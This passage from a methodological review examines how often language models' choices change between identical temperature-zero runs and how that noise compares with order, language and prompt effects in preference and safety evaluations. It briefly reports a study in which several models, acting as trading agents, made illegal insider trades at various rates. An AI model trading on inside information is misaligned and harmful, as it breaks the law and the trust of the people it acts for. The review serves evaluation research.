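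A simple model relates the risk to the strength of the preference. Suppose a flip makes the model follow a new line of reasoning, and a share $q$ of these lines end in "A". Two diverged replies then give different letters with probability $2q(1-q)$. If 88 percent of the replies diverge, as in the table for 700 tokens, the letter changes in 44 percent of repeats when $q$ is 0.5, 16 percent when it is 0.9, and 2 percent when it is 0.99. If the model instead answered with only a letter, a letter with a probability of 0.9 would have a gap of 2.2 and would hardly ever flip. By this estimate, reasoning puts fairly clear preferences at risk as well as near-ties. The true rates are probably lower, because a flip late in the reasoning leaves most of the argument unchanged.

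## How far measured choices move between identical runs

The estimates so far are based on how a rounding error carries through to the answer. Several researchers have instead asked models identical questions more than once at temperature zero and counted how often the choice changed.

### Ten runs of the same exam

Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic study of this kind in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, which they have since revised. They gave five models multiple-choice questions from eight tasks, half from the MMLU exam and half from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning puzzles. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama 3 and the mixture-of-experts model Mixtral-8x7B. Each model answered every question ten times at temperature 0 with a fixed random seed, both with and without a few solved examples in the prompt.

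On some tasks, accuracy differed by 5 to 15 percentage points between the best and worst of the ten runs. The gap of up to 70 percent mentioned in the abstract is between two hypothetical scores, the share of questions that at least one run got right and the share that all ten got right. No two actual runs differed by that much. For Mixtral on college mathematics, the hypothetical scores are 75 and 3 percent, while the median run scored 31.5 percent.

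Atil and colleagues also introduced two measures of agreement. TARr@10, the total agreement rate for raw text, is the share of questions on which all ten replies are identical to the last character. TARa@10 is the share on which all ten give the same answer once a program has extracted it, so "The answer is a)" matches "a) is the answer". The results for GPT-4o with solved examples show how far apart the two can be:

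| Task | Options | Same text in all ten runs | Same answer in all ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a path end where it began? | 2 | 46.0% | 99.6% |
| Humorous edits of band and film names | 4 | 0% | 95.2% |
| European history | 4 | 9.1% | 81.2% |
| Professional accounting | 4 | 4.6% | 66.7% |
| College mathematics | 4 | 0% | 50.0% |

GPT-4o never produced the same text in all ten runs of a question about humorous names, but it nearly always chose the same answer. On college mathematics, half of the questions received at least two different answers. Accuracy varied much less because many changes cancelled out or replaced one wrong answer with another.

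Across all the models, agreement was lower on tasks with longer replies, as expected if each extra token is another chance for runs to diverge. With solved examples in the prompt, agreement was also higher on tasks where the models were more accurate. This fits the idea that answers change mainly when no answer is clearly the most likely, although a correlation across tasks can't establish it.

The extraction program, which Atil and colleagues describe as having many hard-coded parts, may have caused some of the changed answers. One result for GPT-3.5 can't be right as printed, because identical texts contain identical answers. Without solved examples, the model is reported to have given identical texts on 97.2 percent of the humorous names but identical answers on only 95.6 percent.

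### Two runs, five runs or ten

Studies of repeatability report agreement over different numbers of runs, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model gives the rarer one with the same probability on each run, independently of the others.

| Share of runs with the rarer answer | Two runs agree | Five runs all agree | Ten runs all agree |
|---|---|---|---|
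| 1% | 98% | 95% | 90% |
| 5% | 91% | 77% | 60% |
| 10% | 82% | 59% | 35% |
| 50% | 50% | 6% | 0.2% |

If a model gave something other than its usual answer to each question once in a hundred runs, its test-retest agreement (the share of identical items answered the same way in two runs) would be 98 percent, but only 90 percent of items would get the same answer in all ten of ten runs. Atil and colleagues' figures therefore look worse than two-run figures would for the same model.

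Their path puzzle has two possible answers, so it is the closest of their tasks to a forced-choice item. With solved examples, between 84.8 and 99.6 percent of these questions got the same answer in all ten runs, depending on the model. Without examples, the range was 65.2 percent, for Llama 3 8B, to 94.4 percent. When Llama's ten runs disagreed on a question, between one and five of them gave the rarer answer, so two of its runs picked at random would agree on between 81 and 93 percent of the questions on average.

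Four of the five models also produced ten identical texts much less often without the solved examples. The examples may have kept the replies short, leaving fewer tokens before the answer.

### Value choices several weeks apart

*Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (Lee, 2026) directly reports test-retest agreement for values. Lee tested eight models at temperature 0 on psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, which include security, tradition and hedonism. Each prompt names two of the values, a professional field, a level of severity and a deadline. The model must invent a concrete dilemma that fits, then choose option A or B. Lee repeated some of the prompts after three to four weeks, and the models made the same choice in 91.7 to 98.6 percent of cases.

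Each combination of conditions also came in five versions, meant to differ only in the story the model made up. The models made the same choice on all five in just 57.4 to 69.2 percent of cases. Lee concludes from the contrast that the models' value choices vary mainly because of how a dilemma is framed, and much less because of random noise.

The contrast is smaller than it looks, because it compares agreement between two runs with agreement among five versions. When five two-way choices aren't unanimous, they split either four to one, so that six of the ten possible pairs agree, or three to two, so that four do. Two versions picked at random would therefore agree between 74 and 83 percent of the time for the least consistent model, and between 82 and 88 percent for the most consistent. Comparing pairs in both cases shrinks the typical gap between retests and new versions from about 30 points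 to about 15, which still supports Lee's conclusion, but less strongly.

Lee also reports that at least three of the five versions agreed in every case, for every model, and takes this as confirmation that the models have genuine preferences. But with five choices between two options, at least three always agree, even if the choices are random.

A model at temperature zero should write the same story every time it gets the same prompt, so a fresh story for each of the five versions requires some change to the prompt. Lee neither describes the change nor publishes the prompts. The prompts probably differed. If they had been identical, a retest agreement of at least 91.7 percent would imply that about 80 percent or more of the sets were unanimous. Lee balanced the order of the options across the whole study but doesn't say whether it stayed the same within a set of five, so a bias towards one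 letter could explain some of the disagreement.

The retest has problems of its own:

- The model writes part of the question. If it fills in its reply in the order Lee lists the fields, a summary comes before the letter. One token flip in that summary can change the story, so the second choice may concern a different dilemma.
- Lee sent all the prompts through OpenRouter, a gateway that can pass requests for the same open model to different hosting companies. The test and the retest may have run on different hardware, or in different number formats.
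- The stated interval doesn't fit the dates for two models. Lee accessed Gemma 4 on April 9 and Qwen 3.5 on April 10, 2026, and describes the results as a snapshot that ended on April 10. A retest three weeks later would have fallen on April 30 or May 1. Either these two models had a shorter interval, or the listed dates don't cover all the runs.

A provider could also have changed a model or the software that serves it during the three weeks, so the 1.4 to 8.3 percent of choices that changed may reflect such updates as well as rounding differences. For GPT-5 Nano, which may not accept a temperature of zero, the changes might also reflect sampling noise.

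People answer similar questions less consistently than the models do. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, asked 47 Americans to choose among four actions in everyday dilemmas, each representing one of Schwartz's values. Five dilemmas appeared twice in the same session with the options in a different order, and participants repeated their choice 69.4 percent of the time. Random guesses would match 25 percent of the time with four options and 50 percent with Lee's two, so the human figure isn't as far below the models' as it seems. Reordering the options may also have lowered the human figure.

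### The same dilemma 300 times

Asking a model the same question hundreds of times shows how its answers are distributed, which a single retest can't do. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, did this with a published scenario in which an AI agent trades shares and can use inside information. They ran seven models 300 times at each of 11 temperatures from 0 to 1 and recorded how often each one made the illegal trade.

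They report that the rate varied by 3 to 10 percentage points across six repeated runs of 300, whatever the temperature. They conclude that lowering the temperature doesn't reduce this noise, contrary to the common assumption that evaluations at temperature zero are reproducible.

A spread of this size is about what chance would produce. If every reply is an independent draw with probability $p$ of an illegal trade, the rate in a run of 300 has a standard deviation of

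$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{300}}$$

and the highest of six such rates exceeds the lowest by about 2.5 standard deviations on average. That comes to 7.3 points when $p$ is 0.5 and 3.2 points when it is 0.05. A spread of 10 points is still well within the range of chance at 0.5. So the six runs contain no sign of an extra source of noise that affects whole runs, such as a server behaving differently from one day to the next.

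Temperature zero should involve no random draws, so a perfectly repeatable model given the same prompt 300 times would make an illegal trade either every time or never. DeepSeek V3.1 made the trade in 16 of 300 replies (5.3 percent), and Qwen3 235B did so in 5 (1.7 percent). Both rates rose steeply at higher temperatures, peaking at 53.3 percent for DeepSeek and about 30 percent for Qwen3, so the hosts were evidently applying the temperature setting.

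Mistral Small 3.2 made the trade in between 59 and 76 percent of replies at every temperature, including zero. If that result is sound, two identical requests at temperature zero would lead to opposite decisions more than a third of the time. It is the least certain of the three results, because a host that ignored the temperature setting would produce a similarly flat pattern. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B almost never made the trade at any temperature. Their near-perfect agreement may only mean that the scenario was far from a close call for them.

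The claim that the spread doesn't depend on temperature is harder to assess. DeepSeek's rate rose from 5.3 percent at temperature 0 to 53.3 percent at 0.6, so chance alone should have more than doubled its spread. If the spread stayed the same, something other than independent draws was adding noise at temperature 0. Libert and colleagues don't break down the six runs by model or temperature, so we can't check this from the published figures. The three models that never traded can't have varied by 3 points or more, so the range doesn't describe all seven.

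### Refusals on a machine the researcher controls

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran four open models on NVIDIA A100 GPUs with the serving program vLLM, which ruled out silent updates and hardware changes. The models received each of 876 harmful requests from two standard collections five times, at temperature zero and in batches of 32. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each reply as a refusal, partial help or full help.

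Larsen used a different random seed for each of the five runs, which should have had no effect under greedy decoding. The labels still changed on some requests:

| Model | Requests with more than one label | Average share of runs with the most common label |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 98.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 98.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 97.2% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 96.7% |

The last column is also the chance that a single run gives the majority label. Larsen's most prominent figure for temperature zero, 98.7 percent, is the same measure for Llama 3.1 8B alone, with labels from a different judge, Llama 3.1 70B. This measure slightly overstates how reliable single runs are, because each run counts towards the majority it is compared with. If each run were equally likely to get either of two labels, a single run would match the majority of five 69 percent of the time.

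Larsen also checked whether the texts themselves were identical. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the same text in all five runs for 73.4 percent of requests, but Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6 percent. Rounding differences also affected Qwen 2.5 7B unusually strongly in the experiments described earlier.

Most of these differences in text didn't change the label. Llama's text varied on 233 requests and its label on about 44 of those, or 19 percent. Qwen's text varied on 722 requests and its label on 72 of those, or 10 percent. Qwen's wording was much less stable than Llama's, but changes in its wording were less likely to affect the label.

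Some of the changed labels come from the judge. Claude 3.5 Haiku ran at its default temperature of 1.0, so it could label the same text differently on different occasions. Among requests for which all five replies were identical, it gave mixed labels to 1 of 643 for Llama and 9 of 154 for Qwen 2.5. The judge must have caused these, since the replies did not change. If it was equally inconsistent on Qwen's other 722 requests, it would have produced mixed labels on about 42 more. That would leave about 30 of Qwen's 81 changed labels, or 3.4 percent of its requests, due to the model. The true number could be higher or lower, since some kinds of reply may be harder to label than others.

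A preference study that asks for a bare "A" or "B" avoids this problem, because a simple program can read the letter.

### A few questions account for most flips

Most answers never change between identical runs and a few change often, so an average flip rate can wrongly suggest that every answer is slightly unreliable. *The Coin Flip Judge?* shows this most clearly. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, judged which answer was better in pairs of answers to 29 questions, ten times per pair at temperature zero. The flip rate, defined as the share of verdicts that differ from the most common verdict on the same pair, was 2.8 percent for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9 percent for GPT-4.1-mini.

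With 290 verdicts per model, these rates amount to 8 and 23 flipped verdicts. All 23 of GPT-4.1-mini's flips fall on 7 of the 29 questions, so its flip rate was zero on 22 questions and averaged about 33 percent on the other 7, reaching 50 percent on one. A researcher could learn little about any particular question from the 7.9 percent average.

The pairs were deliberately hard to separate. When the two models scored the answers one at a time from 1 to 10, the averages were 9.3 and 9.4. Preference studies that seek out closely matched options create similar conditions.

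Some of these flips may come from the order of the two answers rather than from the server. The study randomised that order in every trial of its main experiment, which ran at temperature 1, and seems to have done the same in the temperature-zero test. If so, the ten prompts for a question weren't identical. A repeatable model that always preferred whichever answer came first would flip on about half of the trials, as happened with the least stable question. The study would have to report the verdicts for each order to separate the effect of answer order from that of the server.

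Lee's results are uneven in a similar way. Retest agreement was often 100 percent for dilemmas about defence and medicine, and slightly lower for those about education and personal care. The five versions of a dilemma most often produced different choices when the choice was between security and universalism (concern for all people and for nature), the two highest-ranked values for seven of the eight models. They almost always produced the same choice when it was between universalism and hedonism, which ranked last or close to it for most of the models. These differences between versions show which pairs of values are close enough for a small disturbance to matter, though they don't measure rounding noise.

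The requests with unstable refusals were mostly for copyrighted text. For 89 percent of these requests, Llama 3.1 8B gave its most common label in fewer than 80 percent of runs across all the temperatures Larsen tested. For every request about self-harm, it did so in at least 80 percent of runs. Larsen suggests that safety training gives clear guidance on self-harm but leaves the model uncertain whether reproducing copyrighted text is harmful. Most of these runs used random sampling, so the figures indicate which requests the model is undecided about, but not how often its response would change at temperature zero.

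The effect of changed answers on a preference scale also depends on how concentrated they are. Suppose a model changes its answer on 5 percent of items between runs. If those items are spread evenly across the options, every option's win rate becomes slightly less certain. If they all involve the same few closely matched options, those options may trade places in the ranking while the rest stays fixed.

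### How much of the change is numerical

To make the studies comparable, the next table converts each result to two-run agreement at temperature zero. Only Lee reports this measure directly. The other figures are calculated from the published rates, with ranges to allow for details the studies don't report.

| Study | Choice | Two-run agreement | Possible causes besides rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
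| Atil and colleagues | Path puzzle, no solved examples | 81–93% (Llama 3 8B) to 97–99% (GPT-3.5) | Answer extraction, changes by the host |
| Lee | Which of two values to favour | 91.7–98.6% | Updates over several weeks, different hosts |
| Libert and colleagues | Whether to trade on inside information | 52–64% (Mistral), 90% (DeepSeek), 97% (Qwen3) | Temperature setting ignored, for Mistral |
| Larsen | Whether to refuse a request | 94–98% | The judge |
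| *The Coin Flip Judge?* | Which of two answers is better | 88–90% (GPT-4.1-mini), 94–97% (GPT-4o-mini) | Order of the answers |

Most of the figures lie between 88 and 99 percent, but this range depends on how many questions in each set have nearly tied answers, so it isn't a fixed property of language models. Libert and colleagues used only one question, and their results run from barely better than chance to almost perfect agreement.

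Each study also has at least one possible explanation besides rounding. The possibilities are easiest to narrow down in Larsen's study, because Larsen controlled the hardware and model, and the texts from both models Larsen checked changed before any judge saw them. Something in the serving process must have caused those changes. Batch-dependent rounding is the obvious candidate, and Larsen attributes the changes to floating-point effects in batched inference but didn't test this.

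In a rough test, Atil and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on local GPUs without the usual speed optimisations and got deterministic results. They also found that GPT-3.5 became more stable after they fine-tuned it. They suggest this was because OpenAI could not share their private version among users, so its batches contained only their own requests. Both observations fit the batch explanation, which later experiments on open models have supported. However, the local run changed the hardware, software and load all at once, and fine-tuning may have made the model assign higher probability to its answers.

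Another local experiment seems to show the opposite. *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models* (Nicholson, 2026) tested five categories of prompts, from vague requests for advice to tasks with strict constraints, and ran each prompt 20 or 30 times. Its main measure is the number of distinct texts divided by the number of runs. At temperature zero, this averaged 0.240 for GPT-4o-mini on OpenAI's servers and 0.093 for a small Llama model on a single local GPU. Nicholson presents the first figure as the model giving different outputs about a quarter of the time, but the measure doesn't account for how often each text appears. If a model writes one text in 24 of 30 runs and six others once each, the measure is 7/30, or 0.23, although most runs agree.

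The local figure of 0.093 is surprising because Nicholson used a batch size of 1, which should have removed the effect of other requests. A perfectly repeatable model would score 0.033 over 30 runs or 0.05 over 20, so 0.093 means two or three different texts per prompt. One possible cause is prefix caching, which can make the first run of a prompt round differently from later ones. That could explain two texts but not three, and Nicholson doesn't say whether caching was on. The paper also calls the local model Llama 3.1 8B in some places and the Llama 3 8B base model in another, so the result is weak evidence until someone repeats it. The score covers only wording, so it doesn't show whether any choice changed.

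A more decisive experiment would ask one model the same forced-choice questions several times on the same hardware, under a realistic and varying load, first with ordinary kernels and then with batch-invariant ones. The drop in changed answers would measure the effect of batch-dependent rounding, and any remaining changes would need another explanation. Larsen proposes a related check, a rerun with strict determinism settings and a deterministic judge. But the settings Larsen names only make a kernel repeat its result for an identical batch, so the result can still change when the batch does.

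None of the studies in the table made this comparison. They report how often measured choices change between nominally identical runs, but the share due to rounding is an inference from experiments on kernels, batches and logit gaps.

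## Numerical noise beside the other sources of variation

In Lee's retests, models repeated 91.7 to 98.6 percent of their value choices. Those figures describe single answers, but a preference study usually reports a win rate over many answers, in which some changes cancel out. The remaining error depends on how many questions the study asks and whether the answers change independently.

### From agreement to error in a win rate

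Suppose a study asks $n$ questions, and on any one run the model picks the option of interest on question $i$ with probability $p_i$. At temperature zero, $p_i$ is 0 or 1 for most questions and lies in between for the unstable ones. The answer to question $i$ then varies between runs with variance $p_i(1-p_i)$. Two runs disagree on it with probability $2p_i(1-p_i)$, because either run can be the one that picks the option. The variance is therefore half the chance of disagreement. If $R$ is the test-retest agreement over all the questions, and the questions flip independently, the win rate from one run has a variance of

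$$\frac{1-R}{2n}$$

The standard error is the square root of this. The table shows it in percentage points for the two ends of Lee's range, alongside the usual error from the choice of questions.

| Source of error | 100 questions | 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Run-to-run changes, $R$ = 98.6% | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Run-to-run changes, $R$ = 91.7% | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Choice of questions, at a win rate of 50% | 5.0 | 1.6 |

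The last row treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger pool, as Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends. It already includes the run-to-run changes. Miller splits the variance of an average score into two parts,

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_i) + \mathrm{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]}{n}$$

where the first part comes from differences between questions and the second from differences between replies to the same question. At a win rate of 50 percent, the two parts of the numerator add up to 0.25. With an $R$ of 91.7 percent, the second part is 0.04, about a sixth of the total. Averaging over endless independent repeats would remove it, but the standard error for 100 questions would only fall from 5.0 to 4.6 points.

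Researchers often multiply a standard error by 1.96 to get a 95 percent confidence interval. This relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent numbers follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that such intervals are inadequate with fewer than a few hundred questions. An interval built from the 100-question column is therefore only a rough guide.

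Run-to-run changes matter more when a researcher compares two runs on the same questions, for example before and after a model update, because the choice of questions affects both runs equally and cancels out. The difference between the two win rates has a variance of $(1-R)/n$. At an $R$ of 91.7 percent, the standard error is 2.9 points for 100 questions and 0.9 for 1,000, so a three-point change in win rate on 100 questions is no evidence that the update changed anything.

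### When more questions don't help

The formula assumes that questions flip independently. That assumption can fail when a server's load is steady, because every question in a run may then follow the same arithmetic path. The errors still tend to cancel if that path tips some near-ties towards an option and others away from it, but not if it tips them all the same way.

Numerical noise could conceivably favor the same letter on every question, because the questions in a forced-choice study usually all end with the same instruction and offer the same two letters as answers. Suppose that one path raises the logit of "A" by 0.05 relative to "B" on every question, and that the difference between the two logits is spread evenly from −2 to 2. The extra 0.05 then changes 1.25 percent of all answers from "B" to "A", and adding more questions doesn't reduce that percentage.

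If the changes on any two questions have a correlation of $c$, the variance becomes

$$\frac{1-R}{2n}\,\bigl[1 + (n-1)\,c\bigr]$$

Survey statisticians call the factor in brackets the design effect. At an $R$ of 91.7 percent, a correlation of only 0.01 raises the standard error for 1,000 questions from 0.6 to 2.1 points, and adding more questions cannot bring it below 2.0.

Nobody seems to have measured this correlation for rounding differences. Libert and colleagues' six repeated runs varied about as much as independent draws would, which is evidence against a large shared error, although their figures don't separate temperature zero from the rest. Balancing the order of the options also helps, because if each option is "A" in half of its questions, a lean towards "A" helps it in one half and hurts it in the other. Balancing doesn't protect against an update that changes the model's preferences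 themselves.

Repeating the same question is even less useful than adding new ones. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cultural values, posed each of 225 scenarios to 20 models at temperature zero, 30 times for most models and 50 times for three of them. Each scenario offers two defensible actions, such as one that follows religious tradition and one that doesn't. The models' self-consistency ranged from 91.7 to 100 percent, with a median near 99.5. As a result, the 6,338 to 11,200 replies from each model contained as much information as 214 to 296 independent ones, or about one per scenario. An analyst who treated 30 replies per scenario as independent would report a standard error about 5.5 times too small.

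### One changed reply on a fitted scale

When one reply changes, a win rate over $n$ comparisons moves by $1/n$, but a fitted scale can move much more if few comparisons connect the options.

A hypothetical study of four holiday destinations compares only neighbours on a provisional ranking, using five wordings per pair at temperature zero. The lake beats the coast 4–1, the coast beats the forest 3–2, and the forest beats the city 4–1. Because these comparisons form a chain, the ratio of two neighbours' best-fitting Bradley–Terry strengths equals the ratio of their wins against each other. The table sets the city's strength to 1 and shows what happens when one near-tied reply flips, so that the forest beats the coast 3–2.

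| Destination | Strength before | Strength after |
|---|---|---|
| Lake | 24 | 10.7 |
| Coast | 6 | 2.7 |
| Forest | 4 | 4 |
| City | 1 | 1 |

The coast and the forest swap ranks. The lake's strength relative to the city also falls by more than half, even though none of the model's answers about the lake changed. The predicted chance that the lake beats the city falls much less, from 96 to 91 percent. Ratios of strengths estimated from sparse data are therefore fragile, while the broad order and the predicted choices are more stable.

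In a larger study, many other comparisons would connect the lake to the city and limit the damage.

Trhlik and colleagues found a similar contrast between order and ratios in real data when they changed the task around a question. They fitted utilities to 50 outcomes and used them to calculate exchange rates, such as how many lives in one region are worth one life in another. The broad order of the categories stayed the same when the task changed, but rankings within a category varied substantially, and the median shift in the exchange rates was a factor of 2.47.

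### Option order, language and context

Swapping the order of the two options usually changes more answers than repeating an identical prompt. In Trhlik and colleagues' comparisons of countries, the choice was the same in both orders in about 80 percent of trials. Some of the other 20 percent may be sampling noise. The rate also varies between studies; in an earlier audit of GPT-4o-mini that Trhlik and colleagues cite, 97 percent of repeated queries agreed after a swap.

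Answers on rating scales can be far less stable. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models standard questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. They then reversed the answer scale, so that it ran from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19 percent of its answers on the sexism test, and Llama 3.1 8B kept 28 percent on the racism test. Random picks from a five-point scale would match 20 percent of the time.

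The models ran at their default temperatures, so sampling noise contributed to these changes. Jung and colleagues also ran a test that serves as a rough control. They changed only the punctuation before the answer, from "Your answer:" to "Your answer?", and most models kept at least 75 percent of their answers. That test had the same sampling noise, so reversing the scale must account for most of the additional changed answers in the worst cases.

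An order effect biases answers in a particular direction, so asking each question in both orders reduces it, but running more questions in the same order doesn't. Didenko and colleagues cite an experiment that compared the two methods at equal cost, using GPT-4 as a judge. Its verdicts matched human ones slightly more often when researchers took three samples and balanced the positions (62.5 percent) than when they pooled six samples in one order (60.9 percent).

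Their own benchmark kept the options in a fixed order after a pilot found no substantial order effect. There is no record of the pilot's sample or effect sizes. The secular or emancipative answer came second in 129 of the 141 scenarios where a word-based check could identify it. A model that favours the second option regardless of content would therefore look more secular and emancipative than it is.

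The same benchmark compares repetition noise with the effects of several deliberate changes. Its score is the share of replies that choose the secular or emancipative option.

| What changed | Change in the score |
|---|---|
| Nothing (two random halves of the same runs) | at most 0.13 points |
| Language, from English to Russian | 2.9 and 3.6 points on average, on the two value scales |
| Topic of the scenario | 20.7 points between the highest and the lowest |
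| Role of the model, such as adviser or agent | 22.4 points between the highest and the lowest |

The first row understates the noise in a single run, because each half averages at least 15 replies per scenario. The last two rows compare different sets of scenarios, so they include differences between the scenarios. Even so, there is little reason to doubt the ordering. For a single run on the 112 scenarios of one value scale, an $R$ of 99 percent would give a standard error of 0.7 points, well below the average effect of translation.

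Trhlik and colleagues also report that the surrounding task changed preferences far more than paraphrasing or temperature did. They compared every pair of tasks for five models and six questions about countries, such as which has the more interesting culture. Of these 300 tests, 37 percent showed a significant difference, compared with about 5 percent expected by chance. Even a perfectly repeatable reply in one task can therefore predict little about the model's choice in another.

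### Dividing up the variance

A variance decomposition estimates how much each source contributes to the total variation. Researchers vary several factors in every combination, then fit a statistical model to the results. Žatuchin (2026), in *Where Does the Noise Come From?*, did this with questions about 20 Central and Eastern European brands, put to three language models in eight languages. One group of prompts used three wordings to ask for a description of the brand. Žatuchin repeated each question in this group five times to separate the noise between identical calls from the other variation.

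| Source | Share of the variance of one reply |
|---|---|
| Repeating the identical prompt | 34.8% |
| Language | 32.0% |
| Particular combinations of brand, language, model and wording | 29.6% |
| Model | 1.7% |
| Brand | 1.6% |
| Wording | 0.3% |

Asking a model about a brand and asking which of two outcomes it prefers are both questions without a correct answer, and in both cases researchers pool many replies to rank the options. In these data, the brand explains less than 2 percent of the variation in replies, so a single reply is nearly useless for ranking brands.

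The shares don't apply to preference studies. Žatuchin used a separate program to score how positive each reply sounded, and didn't record which brand the model recommended. The program rated 91.9 percent of replies as exactly neutral. It scored replies in eight languages, so part of the language share may come from the program rather than the models. The models ran at temperature 0.3, so the first row mixes random sampling with numerical noise. The small share for wording is based on three versions of one request, and the estimates have no confidence intervals yet.

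The way the sources average out is more general. For a study with $L$ languages, $M$ models, $P$ wordings and $K$ repeats, Žatuchin's fitted values give the error variance in ranking brands as

$$\frac{0.0037}{L} + \frac{0.0095}{LMP} + \frac{0.0149}{LMPK}$$

The last term is the noise between identical calls. It has the largest numerator, but any extra call reduces it, including one with a new wording. It makes up 53 percent of the error variance with a single call, and 10 percent with five calls for each of five wordings. Doubling the repeats from there adds 25 calls and lowers the error variance from 0.0062 to 0.0059. Using those 25 calls on five new wordings instead lowers it to 0.0049.

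Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, reaches a similar result with a safety benchmark where three models judged 141 replies as safe or unsafe. The choice of judge contributed 43.8 percent of the variance of the average score, and disagreements between judges over particular replies added 16.7 percent. Noise between identical calls contributed less than 0.5 percent. This is compatible with Žatuchin's 34.8 percent, because Messing's figure describes the average over the whole study and Žatuchin's describes one reply. Messing also found that noise between identical calls was large for individual items.

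On the multiple-choice exam MMLU, which needs no judge, the questions themselves accounted for about 80 percent of the variance and the wording of the prompt for 2.7 percent. Wording matters little there, with accuracy ranging only from 83.9 to 85.3 percent over four wordings. But Messing's simulations show that when a study uses only one wording or one judge, adding questions narrows the reported confidence interval without reducing the error from that choice. The interval therefore misses the true value more often as the study grows. A server condition shared by all the measurements would have the same effect.

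### The dispute over temperature zero

All the agreement rates for greedy decoding are measured at temperature zero, which may not be the setting researchers should use. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, arguing that this can turn the variance into a kind that repetition can't remove.

His example is a set of true-or-false questions that a model answers with one token. At temperature 1, the probability of the answer that scores a point is spread evenly between 0 and 1 over the questions. The variance between questions is then 1/12, and the average variance between replies to the same question is 1/6. Taking $K$ samples per question and averaging them leaves

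$$\frac{1}{12} + \frac{1}{6K}$$

to divide by the number of questions, which approaches 1/12 as $K$ grows. At temperature zero, every probability above one half becomes 1 and every probability below it becomes 0. Replies to the same question no longer vary, but the variance between questions rises to 1/4, three times as much, and repeats can't lower it.

The comparison depends on the number of samples. With one call per question, temperature 1 gives a variance of 1/12 + 1/6 = 1/4, so it is as precise as temperature 0. Miller's objection applies to researchers who can make several calls per question and want to generalise to questions they haven't asked.

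He also shows that greedy decoding can shift the average itself. If the probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, their average is 2/3, but greedy decoding scores a point on 3/4 of the questions. In a preference study the distortion could be much larger. A model with a 51 percent chance of picking the environment over the economy on every question would pick the environment 100 percent of the time under greedy decoding on a server with exact arithmetic. On a real server, numerical noise could flip some of those answers, because every question is a near-tie.

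*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) takes the objection further. It argues that a language model defines a probability distribution over replies, and that a single greedy reply doesn't show the shape of that distribution. This matters most for rare behaviour. If a model gives a dangerous reply to a prompt 2 percent of the time, greedy decoding will probably never produce it, while 100 samples have an 87 percent chance of including it at least once. The paper recommends that researchers aim for stable distributions and stable meaning, and reserve bit-identical output for uses such as debugging and some scientific audits.

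Joshi and colleagues make a strong case against relying on one greedy reply, but a much weaker one against deterministic servers, which their title also criticizes. Rounding differences flip near-ties but make a reply with a 2 percent probability barely more likely to appear, so they don't reveal the model's distribution. A server with repeatable arithmetic can still draw samples at temperature 1. Some of the fragility they report also appears when a researcher paraphrases or reorders the prompt, which works just as well with greedy decoding.

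Didenko and colleagues knew of Miller's advice but still chose temperature zero for their main results. To test the objection, they reran 11 of their 20 models at the vendors' recommended temperatures. None of the 11 scored significantly differently on either value scale, and the model rankings at the two settings correlated at 0.97 and 0.99. This agrees with Mazeika and colleagues' finding that average utilities hardly depend on temperature. But each scale has only 112 scenarios, and Didenko and colleagues say that detecting a three-point difference would typically take about 1,000, so the test could have missed modest shifts. They also concede that their main scores keep any bias that greedy decoding introduces.

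The best argument for temperature zero is that far fewer answers change between runs. In Miller's example, two samples at temperature 1 would agree on only two-thirds of the questions. If the study's questions are the only ones of interest, as when they cover every pair of options, the remaining error comes from variation between replies. With 100 questions and one call each, that error is 4.1 points at temperature 1, compared with 0.8 to 2.0 points at temperature zero for agreement rates in Lee's range. Matching the temperature-zero error by sampling at temperature 1 would take 4 calls per question if $R$ is 91.7 percent, and about 24 if it is 98.6 percent.

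Temperature zero also makes models easier to compare, since vendors recommend different temperatures, which would add different amounts of randomness. But the study then measures the share of questions on which an option leads, rather than how often users would see the model choose it. Miller's advice has an exception for researchers who want to study the model at the new temperature. A study that tracks the leading answers on a fixed set of questions fits that exception, but one presented as a measure of how strongly a model holds a value does not.

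### Reading the option probabilities

When a model answers with only a letter, researchers can sometimes read the letters' probabilities directly instead of choosing between greedy decoding and sampling. In the three-token example from the start, one pass through the model shows that it favours "A" by 73 to 27. Researchers can then swap the order of the options, run the model once more, and average the two results to measure how strongly it prefers one option.

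Miller recommends this method wherever possible because it removes the variance between sampled replies. In his example, one call per question is enough to reach 1/12.

It also makes near-ties much less harmful, although the probabilities still vary from run to run, as Fu and colleagues measured. If the model were exactly undecided on 100 questions and rounding settled each letter independently, like a coin toss, the win rate would have a standard error of 5 points. In the bf16 test described earlier, the logit gap changed by a standard deviation of 0.084, which moves a probability of 0.5 by about 2.1 points. Averaging the probabilities over 100 independent questions reduces that error to 0.2 points.

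Didenko and colleagues note that commercial services rarely expose the probabilities of the options. This is the main obstacle, because it limits the method to open models and a few hosted ones. Any preference the model has for a particular answer letter also affects the results, so researchers still need to present the options in both orders.

A model may also begin its reply with a sentence instead of a letter. If most of the probability falls on the first word of that sentence, the small remainder on "A" and "B" may not reflect the answer the model would have given in full. Jung and colleagues read the answers from the models' text for this kind of reason, citing earlier work that found text answers more reliable than first-token probabilities on multiple-choice questions.

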